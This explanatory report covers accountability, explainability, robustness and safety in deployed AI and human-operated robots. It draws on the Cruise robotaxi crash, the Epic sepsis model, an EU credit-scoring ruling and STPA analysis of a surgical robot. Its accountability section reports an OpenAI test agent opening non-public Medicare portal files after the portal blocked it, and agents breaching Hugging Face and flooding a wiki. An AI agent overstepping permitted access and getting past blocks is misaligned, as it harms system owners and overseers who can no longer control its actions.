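# Accountability, explainability, robustness and safety in deployed AI systems and human-operated robots

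## What do the four words mean, and what is a human-operated robot?

Accountability, explainability, robustness and safety are four properties that governments, standards bodies and engineers ask of artificial-intelligence (AI) systems once people rely on them. These systems include software that scores loan applications and machines that move among people, such as delivery robots, surgical robots and driverless taxis. Many of these machines still involve a person, who may hold a joystick, stand beside an emergency stop or sit in a control room miles away.

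The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states. Usually one organisation, the developer, makes the system and another, the deployer, puts it into use. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is a deployer.

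NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a good starting point for defining the four properties. In summer 2026 NIST still offered the 2023 text, with a notice that it was working on a new version. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those changes don't affect the four definitions, so the definitions may well survive, though NIST could change more than the plan requires. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also announces an April 2026 concept note for a version tailored to critical infrastructure. Newer NIST documents may use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because a recent executive order directs federal agencies to make that change in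 non-statutory documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Safety and robustness

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's framework, gives the definitions. The one for safety comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies. By that definition, a safe system does not, "under defined conditions, lead to a state" that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

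Under that wording, a system fails when it enters a dangerous state, whether or not anyone is injured. A delivery robot that rolls into a traffic lane has failed even if no car is coming. Engineers call such a state a hazard, meaning that it can lead to harm when combined with conditions around the system. The wording also refers to "defined conditions", which somebody has to write down. A 40-kilogram robot moving at walking pace endangers nobody in a locked warehouse at night, but the same robot could endanger children outside a primary school at home time. Defining the conditions more narrowly makes a claim of safety easier to support but less useful.

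Engineers in safety-critical fields often use a different definition of safety, "freedom from unacceptable risk". *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for AI systems that plan and act over many steps. Under this definition, some risk remains and somebody must decide how much is too much. The ISO/IEC definition leaves that decision out. Taken literally, it means no car on a public road would count as safe, since no set of conditions makes driving free of danger. In practice, anyone who applies it still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

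ISO/IEC TS 5723 also defines robustness, as a system's ability to keep performing equally well "under a variety of circumstances". NIST extends this to uses that nobody anticipated at the start. Reliability, which is easily confused with robustness, means performing as required for a given time under given conditions. A thousand completed trips on dry pavements are evidence that a delivery robot is reliable, but testing its robustness takes different conditions, such as snow. The typical problem for AI is distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use.

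NIST groups robustness with accuracy under the heading "valid and reliable", which it treats as the base for every other characteristic. It also notes that accuracy and robustness can conflict. It lists resilience, the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected event, separately, alongside security.

Safety and robustness overlap. NIST says a robust system should minimise harm to people in unexpected settings, which is a safety requirement. Suppose snow covers the delivery robot's cameras and the robot stops. It was not robust to snow, because its performance collapsed. Stopping was probably safe if the robot was on the pavement, but probably not if it was in the middle of a crossing.

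### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Transparency is the extent to which information about a system, its outputs and its use is available to the people who deal with it, including, for NIST, those who do not know they are dealing with an AI system. NIST defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in light of the system's purpose. It distinguishes the three by the questions they can answer. Transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user.

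Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. Transparency means telling the applicant that a model was involved and which of her records it used. An explanation of the mechanism might be that her short employment history lowered her score more than anything else. An interpretation puts the score in context by saying that the bank takes it to mean a high chance of missed payments, and refuses anyone whose chance is above a certain threshold.

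The "how" and the "why" are closely related, and writers on the subject do not separate them consistently. Al-Refai and colleagues, for example, discuss explanations under "transparency and interpretability" and have no heading for explainability. It is simpler to use one word for both, so explainability here means the extent to which someone can give a person a true and usable account of how the system reached an output or action.

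An explanation has to be both true and usable. An engineer could print out every number inside a neural network, but almost nobody could use the printout. A fluent sentence about the loan would be usable, but it might have nothing to do with what the model computed. Al-Refai and colleagues warn of this second problem when they distinguish explanations that give testable evidence from "post-hoc narratives" that merely rationalise an outcome.

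### Accountability

Accountability can be defined as a relation in which an identified person or organisation must explain and justify conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. NIST gives no standalone definition, but it says that accountability "presupposes" transparency and asks developers and deployers to adjust their practices in proportion to what is at stake.

Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a cyclist. The company that deployed it is accountable if it has to account for the crash before a city council that can withdraw its permit. A candid blog post about the crash makes the company transparent, but not accountable if nobody has the power to impose consequences. Those consequences can include liability (the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm), a lost licence or a dismissal.

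Al-Refai and colleagues use "accountability" more loosely, to mean that people can reconstruct actions and failures and assign them to "responsible actors or system components". Tracing a crash to a faulty component is useful, and an inquiry may fail without the logs needed to do it. But a camera module cannot be questioned by a city council or penalized, so someone still has to answer for having chosen, tested or neglected it.

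### How the official lists group them

NIST's list is one of several. In Europe, an expert group that advised the European Commission set out seven requirements, which appear in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The OECD adopted its principles a month later and revised them in 2024. None of these texts is law. The OECD describes its recommendation as a political commitment, and the Commission's expert group followed its guidelines with a checklist for self-assessment. (Legal duties in Europe come from the EU's AI Act.)

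| Property | NIST, 2023 | European Commission expert group, 2019 | OECD, revised 2024 | ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022, as quoted by NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Has its own heading | With technical robustness | With robustness and security | Defined |
| Robustness | Under "valid and reliable" | With safety | With security and safety | Defined |
| Explainability | With interpretability | Under transparency | With transparency | No definition quoted |
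| Accountability | With transparency | Has its own heading | Has its own heading | No definition quoted |

The European expert group and the OECD put robustness and safety together, while NIST separates them. The European heading is especially broad. According to PANELFIT, a guide that connects the group's requirements to European data-protection law, it covers resilience to attack and security, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability with reproducibility. A company could report good progress on "technical robustness and safety" after working only on cyberattacks. NIST's split makes that harder, but it also suggests that robustness and safety are easier to separate than they are in the case of the stopped robot in the snow.

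Organizations also differ on where they place transparency. NIST links it to accountability, since people cannot hold anyone to account for events they know nothing about. The OECD links it to explainability, and wants people harmed by an output to receive enough information to challenge it. Both links are sensible, but they mean that a "transparency" requirement in one document may cover quite different work from one in another. The OECD has also moved material between its own headings. In 2024 it expanded its text on traceability (the ability to follow a result back through data, processes and decisions) and on risk management, and placed both under accountability.

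### Four different kinds of thing

Accountability, explainability, robustness and safety depend on what is around a product as well as on the product itself, so they can't be ticked off like a list of features. A simple test of this is to keep the delivery robot's hardware and software the same and change only what is around it.

Safety depends on both the system and its setting, so nobody can judge it from the machine alone. A robot's safety changes when it moves from a warehouse to a street outside a school. Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions change, so a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it specifies which changes. A robot may cope with rain and dust but fail when a child puts a sticker over a camera.

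Explainability depends on the listener as well as the system. An engineer can work with a time-stamped record of what the robot's sensors detected and which rule triggered the brakes, but the cyclist in hospital cannot, and may need two plain sentences instead. This is why the Commission's expert group asks for explanations "adapted to the stakeholder concerned".

Finally, if the whole fleet were sold to a shell company with no staff and no assets, accountability would be lost even though the code had not changed, because accountability belongs to people and organisations. The OECD's wording reflects this. Its principle on robustness, security and safety begins with what "AI systems" should be, while its principle on accountability begins with what "AI actors" should be, meaning the organisations and individuals who play an active role in a system's life.

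NIST draws this line less sharply. It regards all the characteristics it lists as both social and technical, and adds that accountability and transparency also concern the processes inside an AI system and its setting. That is fair, since people also decide what counts as safe. The difference still matters in practice, because a laboratory test can measure how a robot performs in artificial snow but can't establish that a company will answer for the robot. Although the four properties depend on one another, they sometimes conflict, and progress on one is not evidence of progress on the others.

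### Ways for a person to operate a robot

A human-operated robot is one whose actions a person commands, helps to command or approves while it works, on site or remotely. Autonomy is the opposite extreme. *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics* (Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues, 2024), a review of 42 papers, uses an existing definition that divides any task into sensing, planning and acting. A robot is autonomous to the extent that it does these without external control. It may do one of them alone and need a person for the next, so the robot and the person can divide the work in several ways.

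In teleoperation, a person directly controls a robot's movements from a distance. For example, a drainage contractor may sit in a van and steer a camera crawler through a sewer. The distance can be only a few metres, as when a surgeon operates from a console across the room from the patient.

Under shared control, the operator's command and the machine's command combine into one movement. In lane-keeping assistance, for example, the driver holds the wheel, the car adds a small push, and the front wheels follow the sum. Reinmund and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank, who contrasted it with traded control, where the human and the computer are active at different times.

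In supervisory control, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. For example, a robot scrubs a supermarket floor while an employee watches it and presses the stop button if a toddler wanders over.

In remote assistance, the person does less. The robot controls its own movements, and a helper elsewhere answers a question or suggests what to do. For example, a delivery robot stops at a kerb and sends a picture to a helper, who confirms that the crossing is clear. The robot then drives itself across.

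In variable autonomy, the division of control changes during the task. For example, a hobbyist flies a camera drone by hand, but if the radio link drops, the drone flies home on its own. Reinmund and colleagues describe a disaster-response robot that a remote operator drives while the network works and that must carry on alone when it fails. They also describe a care robot that might only remind one resident to take her tablets, but move about the house and do much more for a resident with dementia. They say shared control need not be variable, since the mix of human and machine control can stay the same throughout. Recurring questions in research on variable autonomy are who starts a change of control, why and when. Methnani (2024), in *Who's in charge here?*, warns that poor or badly timed changes can lead to errors and conflicts over control, and finds that researchers in the field have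 mostly overlooked transparency and explainability.

More automation does not always seem to mean less human control. Lane-keeping assistance, for example, automates part of the steering and still needs a driver who pays attention. Some classifications nevertheless place these modes on a single scale, with the human doing less at each level. Sheridan and Verplank's scale had ten levels, and the car industry's SAE J3016 standard runs from Level 0, where a person drives, to Level 5, where the automation drives under any condition. Reinmund and colleagues report heavy criticism of this idea. Some critics object that more autonomy does not necessarily reduce the need for human control, and that it tends to create new and mentally demanding work for operators. Shneiderman, a computer scientist, instead uses two separate scales, on which a machine can combine high automation with high human control.

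### The borderline case of the robotaxi

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. For most of a ride no person commands it, but some robotaxis have remote helpers. For example, a robotaxi might reach a lane closed by traffic cones, where a worker is waving an arm. The car stops and sends its camera views to a helper, who decides that the worker is waving traffic through on the left and marks a route. The car controls its own steering and braking along that route.

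A robotaxi counts as human-operated while a helper is assisting it, because for the few seconds in which the car acts on the helper's answer, a person's judgement shapes the movement of a heavy vehicle among pedestrians. The helper forms that judgement from a screen, perhaps with a delay and without seeing what lies outside the frame. A remote driver has the same handicaps, and a crash would raise the same dispute over whose decision it was. There is still a decent argument for leaving the car out. The helper never touches the controls and need not watch the ride, so this is neither teleoperation nor supervisory control, and some rides may need no helper at all. A robot vacuum cleaner that runs to a schedule while its owner is at work is not human-operated, because nobody commands it or approves anything while it works.

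## What happens in deployment when one of the four is missing?

This section describes a crash, a hospital model that missed most of its cases, a credit check nobody would explain and a data breach. In each failure, the loss of one property led to problems with other properties.

### Safety: the Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi, which belonged to the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, braked too late, ran over her and stopped. It then moved off again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to the company's *Consent Order* with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator for vehicle safety. She survived with severe injuries.

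*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the car lost track of her apart from a few brief detections. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before it struck her. According to Exponent, braking at that moment would have avoided her completely, but the car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

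The car's collision detector then classified the crash as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that Exponent identified three errors behind what followed: the software had the wrong location for the woman, the wrong part of the car as the point of impact, and the wrong location for the car itself. Because of these errors, the software made the car pull over to the side of the road. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor bump, since a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Here the car started moving about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped again only because the resistance of the woman's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

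*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the crash as an example of an early error spreading to later stages, since a mistake in perception led to a bad plan. That mistake was a failure of robustness, because the detector could not handle an unusual collision. But safety had arguably failed earlier, in the design, because the software allowed a car that had just hit something to move again on the basis of one split-second classification. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote-assistance staff before moving, but they connected only when it was already pulling over. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, which suggests that fixing broken parts would not have prevented the dragging.

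Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles on 7 November 2023. According to the company's description of the defect, which NHTSA quotes, the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

By then Cruise also had a problem with accountability. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, describes a videoconference with NHTSA on the morning after the crash. Cruise employees summarised the crash without mentioning the dragging, and the part of the video that showed it failed to play. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the form asked for "post-crash details". Its follow-up report on 11 October left it out too. NHTSA had received the full video on 3 October, but Cruise did not file a report that described the dragging until 3 November.

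The consequences came from several authorities:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise says that one of the stated reasons was its failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.
- The California Public Utilities Commission fined the company $112,500 in 2024, as SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024) reported.
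- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, along with at least two years of extra reporting.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024. They agreed to defer prosecution for three years, on condition that Cruise cooperate and run a safety compliance programme.

Both federal penalties were for what Cruise reported, not for how its car drove. Cruise also dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce.

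Whether Cruise meant to mislead anyone is less clear than the size of the penalties suggests. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reports that the law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence it had reviewed did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. But Cruise later accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The law firm was also not disinterested. Smith (2024) points out that its clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The admission to prosecutors seems the better evidence, although companies also make such admissions to avoid a trial.

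### Robustness: the Epic sepsis model

A system can also fail without a single event to report. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Epic Systems, a large US health records supplier, sold hospitals a model that calculated patients' risk of sepsis from their electronic health records and could alert staff when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues published an independent check, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

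The comparison covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays. The measure of discrimination was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents gave values from 0.76 to 0.83, but the value at Michigan Medicine was 0.63.

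At the alert threshold the team examined, the model's sensitivity was 33%, meaning it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It still flagged 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those flags were correct. It also added little to what clinicians already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis whom they had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning a hospital should do before it turns on the alerts. The objection is reasonable as applied to the threshold, since a lower one would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms. It is weaker against the AUC of 0.63, which does not depend on a threshold. A single hospital system could still be an outlier, and the gap may partly reflect a different definition of sepsis.

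Lyons, Hofford and colleagues provide cleaner evidence on robustness in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (2023). They applied the same model and the same definition of sepsis at nine hospitals in one network, and the area under the curve still ranged from 0.55 to 0.73. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues returned to Michigan and examined how much of the model's apparent performance came from clinicians. When they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common sign that the doctor already suspects infection, the model did about as well as a coin toss.

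However, in a randomised trial in one hospital's emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) found that patients got antibiotics sooner when doctors and pharmacists received the model's alerts. An inaccurate score can apparently still help if it prompts someone to look at the patient. The Michigan figures also describe an old version of the model. The health news site STAT reported that Epic overhauled it in 2022 and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data, so 0.63 does not measure the current product's performance.

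Robustness failed first here, which put safety at risk. A hospital that relied on the alerts could have missed patients, and one that received too many false alarms could have started to ignore the alerts. The Michigan study measured scores rather than injuries, so it can't show how many people were harmed. The delay in finding the problem had more to do with transparency, because the model was proprietary and a hospital considering a purchase had little information beyond the developer's figures.

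### Explainability: the refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her as too likely not to pay. The customer, known in court papers as CK, asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit assessment company that had supplied the check, how it had arrived at the result.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to a fully automated decision of this kind has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Austria's data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it, but the company resisted, citing trade secrets. An Austrian federal court later found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by giving CK too little information. But the Vienna city authority responsible for enforcing that decision declined to act, saying the company had already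 done enough. CK challenged this in a Vienna court, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach her result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which then decides by weighing the two sides' interests.

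The ruling requires an explanation that is both true ("actually applied") and intelligible to CK. Without one, she could not contest the refusal properly, because she could not tell whether the company had used someone else's debts, an old address or accurate records that suggested a risk. In this case the lack of explainability led to a lack of accountability, because the company could give a result without having to justify it to anyone who could test the justification.

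CK's case also shows that dividing work between companies can make an explanation harder to get. She dealt with the phone company, but the scoring method belonged to Dun & Bradstreet. The same court had partly addressed this problem in December 2023, when it ruled in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the business that receives it relies on it heavily. In CK's case, the court decided what she was entitled to know, not whether she should have had the phone contract, so its ruling doesn't show that her score was wrong.

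### Accountability: the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, by having it research public spending on medicine. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal had blocked its access. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

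Most of the dates below come from government documents tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* set out in order. The date of discovery comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens the non-public files |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers the breach during a review of its models' past activity |
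| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes the breach public |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

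Safety failed first, since the agent did something that neither OpenAI nor the portal's owner had permitted, but the damage was small. The accountability failure was more serious, because nobody in Australia knew about the breach for 84 days and so nobody there could demand an explanation.

OpenAI took the first 54 of those 84 days to find the breach, which points to poor monitoring, and then knew about it for 30 days without telling the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. Waiting is understandable because an early warning may turn out to be wrong, but the NHTSA rules in force when the Cruise robotaxi crashed already addressed this problem by requiring a report within a day and an update on the tenth day. An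 operator could report what it knew and correct it later. At the hearing, Kwon accepted much the same principle, that it is better to notify people even with partial information.

Australia's government was slow too. Services Australia initially rated the incident as low-impact, and the prime minister's office didn't learn of it until nine days after OpenAI's email. The agency had not detected the breach itself, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine the failure to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

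The hearing restored some accountability. Kwon apologised and answered questions in public, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) noted. The committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training tests and had told the New South Wales government about a more recent breach within 48 hours.

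At the time of the hearing, the government was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting of such incidents compulsory, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The committee had so far received only an apology and promises. Cruise's regulators, by contrast, could suspend a permit and fine the company for leaving facts out of a compulsory report.

### What incident counts can and cannot show

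The AI Incident Database seems to have added roughly 400 entries in nine or ten months. Its entries are numbered in sequence. Number 1307, on the *General Public of Australia* page, is a false story that the chatbot Grok repeated after a shooting in December 2025, and number 1707, on the *Government of Australia* page, is the Medicare breach. The trend in recorded incidents across 2025 and 2026 may not be a reliable measure of how safe AI is.

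That is a count of entries, not of what happened in those months. A misleading article from August 2026 is number 1665, and the Medicare breach has a higher number even though it took place two months earlier, probably because it became public only in September. Any count for June 2026 made that summer would have missed the breach, and later counts may still miss other incidents.

Much of the information in the databases depends on companies choosing to disclose it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. Compulsory reporting has gaps as well. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires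 developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the law did not require a report even when OpenAI's agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

The number of reported incidents also rises when developers search harder for them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began an extensive review of its agents' past activity, and by October it had notified more than 100 organisations of security incidents. Some of the rise in 2026 therefore comes from this review. If people rank developers by the number of incidents they disclose, a company that searches thoroughly and reports what it finds will look worse than one that does neither.

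Incident totals also depend on what counts as an incident. *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, covers an outage that it describes as causing no harm under the monitor's definition. The sepsis model, by contrast, could be undercounted, because it could be recorded as one incident or as 1,709 missed cases. That choice would change the year's total far more than most real improvements in safety would.

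Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate, because a rate also depends on exposure, meaning how much people used the systems. If incidents rise by half in a year in which agents carry out three times as many tasks, the number of incidents per task halves even though the total has risen. NHTSA's consent order dealt with this by requiring Cruise to report the miles its vehicles had driven in each postal area. Mileage makes it possible to estimate a rate, but the estimate is very rough when the event is rare. Cruise calculated that before the software update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

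Incident records can still show that a type of failure is possible and how it unfolds. One well-documented crash was enough to show that pulling over after a collision can be dangerous, and engineers did not need a trend to fix the problem. To tell whether robotaxis or AI agents are becoming safer, engineers would need consistently reported incident counts and a measure of how much the systems are used.

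## When is a deployed AI system safe, and how can that be shown?

Incident records only cover failures that have already happened, but whoever deploys a robot has to judge its safety in advance. Engineers usually judge safety by risk, which combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. A system counts as safe if it is free from unacceptable risk.

Severity and probability are hard to combine into a single measure. Suppose one factory arm pinches a worker's finger once in 1,000 hours, while another never pinches anyone but has a one-in-ten-million chance per hour of killing somebody. If the company scores a pinch as 1 and a death as 10,000, both arms have an expected harm of 0.001 per hour. Few people would call the two arms equally safe, and the result depends on the company's choice of 10,000. Many engineers therefore put severity and probability on separate axes of a table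 and mark the combinations they will not accept.

The standard for an acceptable design also changes with technology. British regulators ask companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which roughly means reducing them until a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. A design that is acceptable this year may therefore stop being acceptable once a better brake becomes cheap. Six UK regulatory and assurance bodies discussed autonomous robots at a workshop in Manchester in 2024. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evidence expected there included proof that designers had compared several solutions with the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle in mind.

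### A hazard analysis of a surgical arm

A safety assessment starts with a search for hazards, because nobody can estimate a risk they haven't thought of. One method is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) is the practical guide to it. In STPA, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, map who or what controls each part of the system, identify commands that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about.

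In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015), Alemzadeh, Chen, Leveson and colleagues applied STPA to RAVEN II, a research robot for remote surgery. The surgeon moves hand controls at a console while pressing a foot pedal. Software converts the movements into motor commands, and a separate, simpler computer operates the brakes.

After reviewing almost 1,500 accident reports on surgical robots, the team defined three kinds of loss: a patient's death, a patient's injury or serious complication, and costly damage to the equipment. Three hazards could lead to these losses:

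- The arm or its instruments move to an unintended place, at an unintended speed or at an unintended time.
- The arm or its instruments collide with something or come under unintended stress.
- The robot becomes unavailable or stops responding during the operation.

The next step is to look at commands. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways in which a command can cause a hazard: a controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Alemzadeh and colleagues also consider commands that the machine does not follow. Each unsafe command leads to a constraint, a requirement that would rule it out. For a surgical arm, the results might look like this:

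| Problem with the command | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The surgeon presses the emergency stop, but the brakes stay off | The brakes must engage whenever someone presses the stop |
| Given in the wrong state | The software sends a motor command while the pedal is up | The software must send no motor command unless the pedal is down |
| Mistimed | A movement command arrives late, when the tissue has already shifted | The robot must discard commands older than a set limit |
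| Wrong duration | The arm keeps moving after the surgeon releases the pedal | Movement must end within a set time of the pedal's release |
| Not followed | The software commands a movement, but a broken cable leaves the instrument where it was | The robot must compare actual positions with commanded ones |

The analysts then look for causes. For example, a faulty connection might make the main software register the pedal as down while the brake computer registers it as up. Engineers can also use the list of causes to decide where to test. Alemzadeh and colleagues deliberately introduced errors at these points while RAVEN II repeated a recorded surgical movement. In 23 scenarios, they corrupted the console inputs or the control calculations. The built-in checks forced an emergency stop in nine of them, but six ended in unintended movements, collisions or broken cables.

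The research robot RAVEN II checked motor commands in software, with no hardware check as a backup. Its brake computer also received no feedback from the motors and brakes, although the robot's original specification required it. Because the team caused faults on purpose in a research robot, the results can't show how often commercial surgical robots fail. They are more useful for identifying missing safeguards.

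### Why a safe model is not enough

Accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Leveson therefore argues in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* that engineers should shift their attention from making components more reliable to enforcing constraints on how the whole system behaves. Thomas (2024) gives an example in a later *STPA Introduction*: a spacecraft's computer disabled its thrusters in the air because its stored data wrongly indicated that the craft was on the ground. The software did what its designers had specified. Consultants likewise found no hardware or software fault in the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian.

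In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI and argues that technical choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. One of his cases is a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance feature failed to brake for a truck crossing its path. US investigators found that the system could not identify the truck and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. A better vision model might have detected the truck but would not have kept the driver alert. Dobbe suggests either making such predictable scenarios detectable or restricting the vision system to situations where its errors cannot be dangerous. The restriction would improve safety without changing the model.

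A weakness of this approach is that a constraint rules out only hazards that somebody has listed. Listing them is manageable for a surgical arm but much harder for a robot that takes open-ended instructions. Dobbe warns that the flexibility of AI systems makes his strategies difficult to apply.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-driven robots, accepts that no model is enough by itself, but points out that a dependable controller cannot determine whether a task is appropriate. A kitchen robot could hand a toddler a glass of bleach slowly and gently, within every limit on speed and force. To prevent that, the model has to identify the bleach, or at least register enough uncertainty to ask someone. The survey describes training methods that score task success and safety separately and keep the safety penalty within a set limit. It also notes that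 a single penalty score may give too little weight to rare, severe events.

Better models also reduce the burden on other safeguards. Suppose a model proposes a dangerous movement once in 100 hours, and a safeguard misses one in 1,000 of these. A dangerous movement then gets through about once in 100,000 hours. If the model proposed them a tenth as often, one would get through about once in a million hours. This calculation assumes that the model and the safeguard fail independently. If both use the same camera, a dirty lens could make both fail at once. This is a good reason for the expectation, recorded at the Manchester workshop, that tests should show that the AI and the safety system are independent.

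### Limits, monitors and filters

The simplest safeguard is a limit on speed or force that applies whatever the model or the operator commands. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so halving an arm's speed cuts its energy to a quarter. *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a limiter that requires no information about the controller it restricts, so it suits learned models that nobody can fully inspect. The limiter restricts the arm's total energy, including the energy of movements away from people, so it can be stricter than necessary.

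A limit can also depend on where people are. Suppose a worker walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards her at 1 metre per second. If the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a stop, she covers 0.64 metres and the arm covers 0.25 metres before it stops. The robot therefore has to detect her when she is at least 0.89 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error.

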